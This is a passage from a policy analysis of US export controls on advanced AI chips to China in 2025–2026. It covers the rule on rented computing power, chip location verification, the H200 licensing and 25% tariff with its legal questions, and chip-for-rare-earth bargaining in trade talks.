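The same company could avoid this conversation by splitting its order for 5,000 B200s into lots below the threshold, which would require 17 unlinked sites. This would be inconvenient and make the chips much less useful for training, but no provider would have a reason under section 744.24 to ask for a licence.

A company could also move its headquarters to avoid the requirement, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are based. A start-up that really relocates from Shanghai to Singapore may fall outside it, even if most of its engineers stay in China. Providers must also investigate whether people in China own or control the customer, but BIS would still have to decide when a Singapore headquarters is one in name only.

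BIS has limited capacity for this work, and Megaspeed shows how long a single case can take. Under the new rule, it must also review chip shipments to five more countries, applications from data centres around the world, and monthly reports. If officials approve most applications without a close look, poorly supervised buyers will keep getting chips, but if they examine each one closely, honest buyers in Jakarta and São Paulo could wait a long time.

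The duty to investigate customers shifts some of the work onto companies. This is probably the only way to supervise a market of this size, but it will work less well with a small company set up to serve one Chinese tenant.

### Location verification

Congressional bills from May 2025 would require chips to be able to verify their location. According to ABC News, proposals in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they stay where they are allowed.

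One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away:

5 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 500 km

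Johor is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the closest part of China, and a signal takes at least 20 milliseconds to travel that distance and back. If a chip in Johor replied to a server in Singapore in less time than that, the server could confirm that the chip had not gone to China. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive faster than a signal can travel.

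This can still fail if someone extracts a chip's secret key and leaves a small computer in Johor to answer on its behalf while the chip works in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The server would detect that it had stopped answering, but officials would still have to work out whether someone had stolen it or it had broken down. The method also doesn't cover older chips that can't answer such a request.

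For the five countries, where BIS is worried about diversion, location checks would be a real improvement on occasional visits. They would have flagged missing Megaspeed processors within days. But they would do little to enforce the rental limit in section 744.24, because a chip that Tencent rents in Osaka is where it should be, and its signal doesn't show who is paying for it. To enforce that limit, BIS needs contracts, bills and usage records, which it has to request from providers.

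### Is it worth closing this route?

The simplest argument for the rule is that it made little sense to let Chinese companies rent the chips they were forbidden to buy. The Institute for Security and Technology called remote access a "path of least resistance" for such companies. ChinaTalk estimated that they rented more than half as much compute as they had inside China.

Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia and its forecast of slower releases are early evidence that the rule affects Chinese developers. The rule may hurt its larger rivals ByteDance and Alibaba less, because they have more money, more chips in China and a possible claim to the exception for recommendation systems.

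The main economic cost falls on the companies that rent out the computing power. If Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, King's lower figure, and pay about what Tencent pays, the business is worth roughly $7 billion a year, though some of it may be in the United States and unaffected. While chips are scarce, most providers should be able to find new customers, but those that built for a single customer are at greater risk. Datasection, for example, now needs a foreign government's licence to carry out its Osaka contract in its own country.

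That will annoy governments as well as companies. Singapore was already complaining in November that Washington had given it little help with the Megaspeed investigation, and the same month it appeared on a list of countries with a high risk of diversion. BIS needs Singapore's police and company records to identify front companies there. Local officials could tighten their own checks, partly to get off the list, or cooperate no more than they have to.

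Law firms have so far advised companies to comply and to raise objections in formal comments. Morrison Foerster expects "major implications" for a broad set of businesses and identifies the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for comments. Providers would benefit from a higher threshold. Raising it to cover only frontier-scale training would let BIS concentrate on a few dozen large customers, but it would also make it far easier for customers to stay under the threshold by splitting an order.

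A deeper objection, from Tan, is that cutting off access too early gives up leverage and speeds China's switch to its own chips. How strong this objection is depends on how soon Huawei can supply enough chips. China's production now falls well short of demand, so a developer that loses rented chips mostly has to make do with less computing power, and the ban on sales had already given it a reason to buy Chinese chips. Case-by-case licences also leave BIS some influence, since it can allow harmless rentals and refuse dangerous ones if it can tell them apart.

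## Sales to China with a share for the US government: the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a fairly weak AI chip, to China. Nine months later it began licensing sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful, in exchange for 25% of each chip's value. Chinese companies could now apply to buy good American chips instead of renting them abroad. By late 2026 the United States had approved far more of these chips for sale than Beijing had let in.

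### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to stay under the US performance limits. The chip's reduced calculating speed made it poorly suited to training large models, but its strong memory made it good at inference (running a finished model for users), according to *Back to the Future*, a note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, according to NVIDIA (2025). The government did not publish a rule with the letter, which made the requirement easy to reverse.

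The Trump administration reversed the H20 ban in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, quotes Trump as saying he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something".

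If H20 sales had returned to their old level, the government's 15% share would have been about $690 million a quarter from Nvidia. The Tax Policy Center cites a Wall Street estimate of about $2 billion in total. According to a company filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia had paid the government nothing by late August because it had not shipped any H20s under its licences. The filing described the 15% as an "expectation" of US officials. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, Fortune (2025) reported.

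### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. BIS wrote the licensing half of the arrangement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026). BIS now decides applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if a chip is below two limits:

- a TPP of 21,000
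- a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, but its memory is faster, at about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS names both chips as examples and seems to have chosen the limits to fit them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips far exceed those limits. The policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new chip for China just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

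The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan and for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. An application to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou therefore gets an easier review than one to send them to its Singapore subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia, although American officials would find the Malaysian site much easier to inspect.

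The rule also caps volume. For each chip model, an exporter has to show that the total processing power it sends to China will be at most 50% of the total it has shipped to American users since the model went on sale. If Nvidia had sold 1 million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. The cap rises only when Americans buy more H200s, and they are moving to newer chips, so in practice it is close to a fixed quota.

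Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. This requirement would be hard to meet if read strictly. Dong points out that the H200 and Nvidia's newest chips use the same production processes at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC doesn't have enough capacity for all its customers, so almost any new H200 made for China could displace a chip for an American buyer. Chips that Nvidia had already made would be less of a problem.

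The remaining conditions concern the customer:

- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, or to anyone on the Entity List, and such users must not have remote access to them.
- The customer has to describe its know-your-customer checks and the physical security of its site.
- The exporter has to list any cloud customers who will use the chips remotely and who are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia or six other places.
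- A customer that rents out the chips must not pass model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS. It also must not give a forbidden user remote access to any algorithm trained on them.

### Collecting the 25%

The government collects its share as an import tariff, although the chips are on their way to China. An H200 takes this route:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings it to the United States.
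2. The importer pays a tariff of 25% of its value.
3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from the batch to confirm that the chips match their stated performance.
4. Nvidia sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS and ships the chips to China.

At an assumed import value of $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500 a chip, or about $560 million on an order of 75,000.

Trump imposed the tariff in a proclamation published in the Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, government bodies and most other domestic uses, so the tariff applies to little except chips that will be re-exported.

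The proclamation bars exporters from reclaiming the charge through drawback, a refund of duty often available to companies that re-export imported goods. Companies can usually avoid duty by holding goods in a foreign-trade zone, which counts as outside US customs territory for tariffs, and exporting them from there. But BIS requires the testing to take place inside customs territory, which appears to prevent this.

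The test seems to have little other purpose, since Nvidia has been selling the H200 for years and its specifications are well known. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, explains that the administration needed a way to collect the money without calling it an export tax, and the testing requirement provided one.

### Is the charge legal?

The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers, forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Dong argues that both the 15% and the 25% are such fees. The government can reply that customs officers collect the 25% under a different law and that BIS charges nothing. Dong considers this only a formal difference, because the chips enter the United States just to qualify for the licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs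 on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the question debatable. The words "in connection with" could cover a fee charged under another law, but no court seems to have interpreted them.

The second problem is the Constitution's Export Clause, which bans any tax or duty on goods exported from an American state. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports, because those taxes burdened the process of exporting. The Court allows general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole income.

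The trade analyst Clark Packard told Reason (2025) that the 15% deal was probably lawful under one of those income tax cases, *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918). That precedent looks weak here because the 15% applied only to sales of certain chips to one country. Packard's stronger argument is that if H20s went to China directly from the Asian countries where they were made, they were not exported from any American state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still thought the 15% share was likely unconstitutional, though it doubted that anyone would challenge it soon.

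Packard's defence does not apply to the H200 arrangement. Bringing the chips to the United States allowed the administration to rely on a tariff law, but it also made the chips American exports. The administration cannot easily defend the 25% as payment for a service either, because the charge rises with the value of the chips rather than the cost of handling them, and the laboratory that tests them charges its own fees.

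The tariff law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The proclamation cites America's dependence on foreign chips but exempts nearly all the chips Americans use. Supporters could answer that Nvidia can avoid the tariff by making its China-bound chips in the United States, and that courts have usually deferred to presidents on such tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a different law, on economic emergencies, does not authorise tariffs, but noted that Section 232 authorises duties.

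The critics have the better case on substance, mainly because Trump openly described the payments as the price of the licences. But a court can rule only if someone with a real injury sues. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since it could lose the licences if it won. Two of its shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they sought company records rather than an end to the charge. Dong lists others who could claim an injury, including rival chipmakers such as Huawei, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, American buyers whose orders arrive late, and states that collect less tax from Nvidia. The Congressional Research Service is less sure who would qualify.

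### What the United States approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives these figures for individual buyers and their subsidiaries:

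| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

The figures in the table add up to 572,000 chips, so other buyers account for about 308,000. None is above 75,000, which fits reports of a limit of 75,000 chips per customer. But Tencent and ByteDance each got 150,000 by using a subsidiary to buy from the second supplier, so the limit seems to apply to each buyer's purchases from one chipmaker. The limit does little to stop a large corporate group from building a very large cluster. By Heim and Egan's figures, 75,000 chips as fast as the H100 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 38 days.

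The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The department replied that applicants had to meet significant security requirements. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, which weakens the criticism somewhat.

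There are other signs of haste. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia also asked to use intermediaries that the House Foreign Affairs Committee suspects could be fronts for smuggling, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

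### What China let in

The approvals were for chips that had not yet shipped, and most of those chips never reached a Chinese data centre. As of May 2026, no H200s had arrived. In July, Kessler told the committee there had been "very few" shipments. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. James put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 in the records, and said most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

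By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. Chinese officials had told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. The Institute for Security and Technology says that Beijing had earlier reportedly required some buyers to buy Chinese chips as well, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

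Chinese companies wanted many more, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times its price a year earlier. Small numbers of H200s were entering China through middlemen, so buyers had begun to evade Beijing's import limits too. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the US controls allow, worth over $35 billion at list price.

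Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is roughly 65,000 to 95,000 chips at $25,000 to $37,500 each. The higher price is an eighth of the server price a year earlier. The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong does not fit these sales, because $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 per chip. Either Nvidia had not counted most of the stockpile as sales that quarter, or the reported number, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

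If Nvidia paid the tariff on the full $2.4 billion, the government collected about $600 million. It would have collected less if the chips' declared import value was below their sale price.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. So Beijing's import policy, and then Nvidia's decision, kept sales far below what the United States had licensed. If Beijing relaxed that policy, the chips in Hong Kong could reach Chinese data centres within weeks.

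### What full sales could have done

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines what would happen if China got every chip the cap allows. IAPS estimated American sales of the H200 and MI325X at a little under 2 million chips in 2025, which would put the cap, set at half of American sales, at about 890,000. BIS approved 99% of that number in less than six months. The true cap may be somewhat higher, because the rule counts American sales from each chip's launch, and Nvidia began selling the H200 in 2024.

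IAPS makes three main estimates:

- China's total processing power would rise by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026.
- With 280,000 H200s, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek would match Colossus 2, the largest data centre of the American company xAI, as it stood in March 2026.
- With 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported.

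The first estimate depends heavily on the baseline. If 890,000 chips are a 250% increase, the baseline is only about 356,000 H200s' worth of computing power, or somewhat more if many of the chips are AMD's faster ones. ChinaTalk estimated that China already had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, so IAPS's baseline is probably what China would have added in 2026, mainly from its own factories. That fits the Institute for Security and Technology's comparison, in which sales at the cap would be more than twice China's expected output of comparable chips. 890,000 H200s would increase the total in ChinaTalk's estimate by about half.

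The Colossus 2 comparison assumes that one company gets 280,000 chips. The largest approvals in the table were for 150,000 chips, split between two incompatible kinds, so no buyer listed there could have matched Colossus 2 with these chips unless it pooled them with other buyers.

The estimate of users assumes light use. Sharing 100,000 chips among 800 million people gives each person about five and a half minutes of one chip's time a month. That may be enough for occasional questions to a chatbot, since a chip can answer many people at once. It would be too little for users who run AI agents for hours at a time.

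All three estimates also assume that Beijing allows the chips to be imported. The roughly 10,000 chips that several companies received would take more than nine months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so they add useful computing power but not enough to match the leading American laboratories.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

The main argument for selling is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will not switch to Huawei's. Rhodium Group quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as wanting to get them "addicted to the American AI stack". Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is harder to use. Under a ban, Chinese developers have to learn CANN, report its faults and pay for its improvement. If they can buy Nvidia's chips, Huawei earns less money, gets less practice and has a weaker product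 to sell abroad.

Rhodium Group calls the more general version a "sliding scale". The United States would let China buy better chips as Huawei's improve, so that Nvidia always has something slightly better on sale. The Biden administration had preferred to freeze the permitted level and let the gap widen as American chips advanced. The move from the H20 to the H200 looks like a step up the scale, but the January rule's limits don't rise automatically, so BIS would have to raise them again to allow Blackwell sales.

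Opponents of sales have several counterarguments. Rhodium Group argues that a sliding scale gives China a reason to support Huawei, because the United States would have to loosen its controls further every time Huawei's chips improved. Chinese companies also expect more bans like those of the past few years, so they have good reason to keep a second supplier. Huawei is reportedly developing software that lets programs written for CUDA run on its chips, which would make switching easier.

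Huawei also can't yet make enough chips for Nvidia to take many customers from it. It made an estimated 805,000 AI chips in 2025, well short of Chinese demand, and by its own plans won't match the H200's performance until late 2027 at the earliest, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, each H200 sold to China mostly adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The dependence argument then rests on software habits, which could still matter in a few years when Huawei has more to sell.

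A country can depend on American chips without depending on American AI. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware. Those models compete with American ones, and many Western companies use them. An Nvidia chip can run anyone's model. This makes chip exports different from Huawei's successful sales of 5G phone networks, which supporters of exports often cite, because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment also has to use its software.

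The 25% charge also works against the goal. If Nvidia passes it on to customers, American chips become more expensive in China and Huawei's become more attractive. The security conditions have a similar effect, because a Chinese company that has to tell the US government who uses its computers has another reason to buy Chinese chips.

Beijing's behaviour in 2026 is the best evidence so far, and it partly supports both sides. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips enough to pay triple the old price on the unofficial market. This is the attachment Lutnick described, and Beijing apparently took the risk of dependence seriously enough to hold back chips its own companies needed. But the argument works only if China's government lets that dependence develop. Instead, the government let in small numbers of chips for training, where Nvidia's advantage is greatest, and told companies to use Chinese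 chips for much of their other work. The Institute for Security and Technology expected this in February 2026, when it wrote that the H200 might be a temporary bridge while China's own production grows.

### Checking what happens to the chips

The laboratory test confirms what a chip can do before it leaves the United States, but no comparable check confirms who uses it in China. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" what applicants certify, but it has no power to enter a Chinese data centre without permission. Nvidia has to rely on what its customers report, and the Chinese government, which has authority over those customers, may want the army to have the chips.

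Suppose Tencent installs 75,000 H200s in its own data centre and gives BIS an accurate list of cloud customers. A year later, a software company on that list takes a contract from the People's Liberation Army and runs the work under its existing account. Tencent may not know, and if it does, it has no obvious reason to tell the US government. There is demand for such work. IAPS notes that researchers have found dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models.

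The Chinese military can also benefit from the chips without using them itself, because Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. The rule forbids cloud providers from passing weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users, but BIS did not explain how this applies to models that their developers publish. Read literally, the rule could stop Alibaba from publishing models trained on its H200s. If BIS allows publication, the condition will do very little to keep those weights from the military.

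Location checks would help less in China than in Southeast Asia, because these chips are allowed to be there. Nvidia's location software appeared in early 2026 to work only on Blackwell chips, and early versions of such systems were accurate only to within a few hundred miles, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Even if the software worked on an H200, a location that imprecise could not show whether the chip was in Tencent's building or in a military laboratory in the same city.

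Sales therefore reduce the demand for smuggled chips, since the main buyers can get chips legally, but they increase the number of chips that officials can't trace afterwards. BIS also can't cut off access to a chip in China the way a cloud provider can close a rental account. Its only real sanction is to refuse the next licence, which is a weak threat to a company whose government is already limiting its purchases.

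### Bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill that December. BIS's requirement that exports not delay American orders has a similar aim, but it relies on the exporter's own certification, and BIS can drop it without a vote.

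H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would go much further. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would generally bar BIS from licensing certain chips for China and other countries of concern unless Congress approved the licence by joint resolution. Each approval would need a majority in both houses and normally the president's signature, which would come close to restoring the ban. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, is the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and released the licensing records. In November 2026 the Commerce Department was still citing the January rule as the basis for its H200 licences.

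Congress could also settle part of the legal dispute over the 25% share, though it can't authorise a charge that violates the Export Clause. It could amend the ban on licence fees to permit such charges, or instruct officials to ignore revenue when they decide which exports to allow.

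## Chip controls in US–China trade bargaining

Since 2025 the United States and China have negotiated over export controls in their trade talks. American companies sell the best AI chips, and China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, 17 metals that industry needs for strong magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Officials have described some of the resulting changes in controls as exchanges. Where they haven't, a link based on timing is only a guess, since two controls can change in the same month for unrelated reasons.

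### Magnets and the H20, April to July 2025

On 4 April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. They include dysprosium and terbium, which go into the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Five days later the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. American officials had already been considering limits on the H20 for months.

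Negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. Between the two meetings, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After London, China's Commerce Ministry said it would approve eligible applications to export controlled goods, and that the United States would lift a series of restrictions in return. Washington lifted the software restriction in early July. Both governments therefore described an exchange of some export controls for mineral licences.

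It is less clear whether the H20 was part of that trade. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that there was no swap of chips for rare earths. In July, when the administration allowed H20 sales again, Bessent called the H20 a bargaining tool that he had used in Geneva and London, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the sales to the magnet deal. China's statement after the London talks had not mentioned the H20. Nvidia's chief executive had also met Trump days before the reversal, which could equally explain it. American officials had a reason to describe the sales as part of a bargain afterwards, because a trade for magnets is easier to defend than a favor to Nvidia.

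### The subsidiaries rule and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025). Until then, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. Under the new Affiliates Rule, any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations faced the same restrictions as its owners. Their stakes were added together, so the rule covered a firm in which one listed company held 30% and another 25%.

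On 9 October China announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far. They added five metals, including holmium and ytterbium, and covered some processing equipment and battery materials. They also applied to products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States claims authority over chips made in Taiwan. Three days later the Commerce Ministry complained that Washington had kept adding restrictions since the latest round of talks, including the subsidiaries rule. It defended China's own controls as a matter of national security.

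Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year from 10 November. Kharon reported that Bessent said the United States would suspend its rule "in return for the suspension on [China's] rare-earth licensing regime". This is the best-documented exchange of the period. The subsidiaries rule had been in force for six weeks when the suspension began.

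China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, according to *Trump-Xi deal*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. It suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that the chip and arms industries use. China had imposed that ban in December 2024, one day after BIS tightened its controls on high-bandwidth memory.

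The two governments disagreed about how much China had promised. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. But China suspended only the October controls, and exporters still need a licence for each shipment of the seven metals it restricted in April. Chinese officials can therefore keep to the suspension and still hold up American orders for dysprosium.

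The White House document included no promise about AI chip sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and said he had told Xi and that Xi had responded positively. The published terms require a payment to the US government and nothing from Beijing. Trump may have allowed the sales to support the truce, but the only public evidence of this is that he announced them about six weeks after Busan.

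### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi visited Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the meetings as new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks and a longer truce. It lists no change to chip controls.

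Both governments kept adding restrictions between the summits. On 31 May BIS reaffirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence to buy advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026) but made no specific threat. On 22 June China put ten American companies on its export control list and shut 46 out of government purchasing. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) described a return of tit-for-tat moves. That may be right, but the June measures targeted particular companies, and the October 2025 controls stayed suspended.

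American officials also complained that too few minerals were arriving, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told the Senate so in July (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027. The two sides had planned two extensions of six months each. Greer later said they settled on two months because the US doubted China's compliance (EconoTimes, 2026, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*).

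Formal extensions followed in November, renewing the documented exchange from Busan. BIS extended its suspension of the subsidiaries rule to 10 January, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). On 9 November, China did the same for its October 2025 controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

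On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on rented computing power. The next day, China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the same day that the measures departed from what the two presidents had agreed and that China would "take countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

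Neither ministry said which agreement the rule broke. At Busan, the United States agreed to suspend one rule but did not promise to stop issuing new ones. Beijing seems to have understood the truce as a broader promise not to escalate. Greer argued that retaliation would be disproportionate because the new measures closed loopholes in an existing policy and Chinese buyers could still apply for licences. He conceded that some retaliation would not be unusual.

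The meeting was friendly. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had said it would focus on carrying out the Busan deal and that Trump would not raise the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive. According to China Money Network, the Chinese account was that the two sides promised to cooperate more on AI, and that Xi said disagreements they could not settle at once "should be managed constructively". The rule on rented computing power took effect on the day of the meeting.

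The rule's timing has at least two possible explanations. Bessent negotiates with China and his department helped write the rule, so he may have wanted something to trade in Shenzhen. Or he and his allies may have wanted the rule in place before Trump could trade it away. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis said in the article China Money Network carried that officials in Beijing blame divisions inside the administration for the new restrictions, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Trump himself. No public document shows that either side offered to exchange the rule for minerals.

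On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, China extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A ban on exports to American military users remained in force. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated Voice of America report, cites analysts who connect the extension to the truce because the dates nearly match. Beijing did not make the extension conditional on the chip rule.

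### The position in early December

As of early December, China had not withdrawn its threat of countermeasures, and the two governments had not agreed to extend the truce past 10 January. Greer said an extension depended largely on whether rare earths arrived "in the volume and pace that we need". He expected shipments to rise and said Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests for licences. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

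Several deadlines then fall close together:

- **10 January 2027:** the truce ends, and with it the suspension of the subsidiaries rule and of China's October 2025 controls.
- **19 January:** public comments on the rule about rented computing power are due.
- **27 January:** China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony ends.
- **17 February:** data centres need a licence to keep serving their existing large Chinese customers.

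BIS will therefore be deciding on rental licences while the two governments argue about minerals. It could approve or delay those licences as part of a bargain without changing the rule. There is no evidence that it plans to, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a bargain because BIS normally keeps its licensing decisions confidential.

There is pressure inside the United States for tighter controls. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that the government would tighten them if chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and take over in January, and an analyst at the International Crisis Group expects them to push for stricter enforcement. But Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), considers a muddle the most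 likely outcome, partly because Washington will be too afraid of Chinese retaliation to commit fully to stricter controls.

### What each side can take back

The concessions differ in how quickly a government can withdraw them and in what the other side keeps afterwards.

| Concession | How to withdraw it | What the other side keeps |
|---|---|---|
| US pause of the subsidiaries rule | Let the pause expire on 10 January | Goods that subsidiaries bought during the pause |
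| US licences to sell H200s | Refuse new licences and revoke unused ones | Every chip already delivered |
| US licences to rent out computing power | Order the provider to stop | Models already trained |
| China's pause of its October 2025 controls | Let the pause expire on 10 January | Minerals already shipped |
| China's licences for the seven metals from April 2025 | Delay or refuse them on any day, without an announcement | Minerals already shipped |

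Under the Busan truce, the US and China each paused a set of controls in exchange for the other doing the same. If talks fail, both sets return automatically. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026), an article from The Conversation, warned in September that this could stop production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

Pausing the subsidiaries rule has weakened US export controls, though it probably hasn't given Chinese companies many more advanced AI chips, since their subsidiaries need a licence for those anyway. The pause matters more for weaker chips, manufacturing equipment and other goods, and for enforcement. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, it also named its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. If the rule had been in force, the Megaspeed listing would have automatically covered Speedmatrix and any subsidiaries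 investigators had not yet found, provided Megaspeed owned at least half of each.

### Why chips for minerals is a lopsided trade

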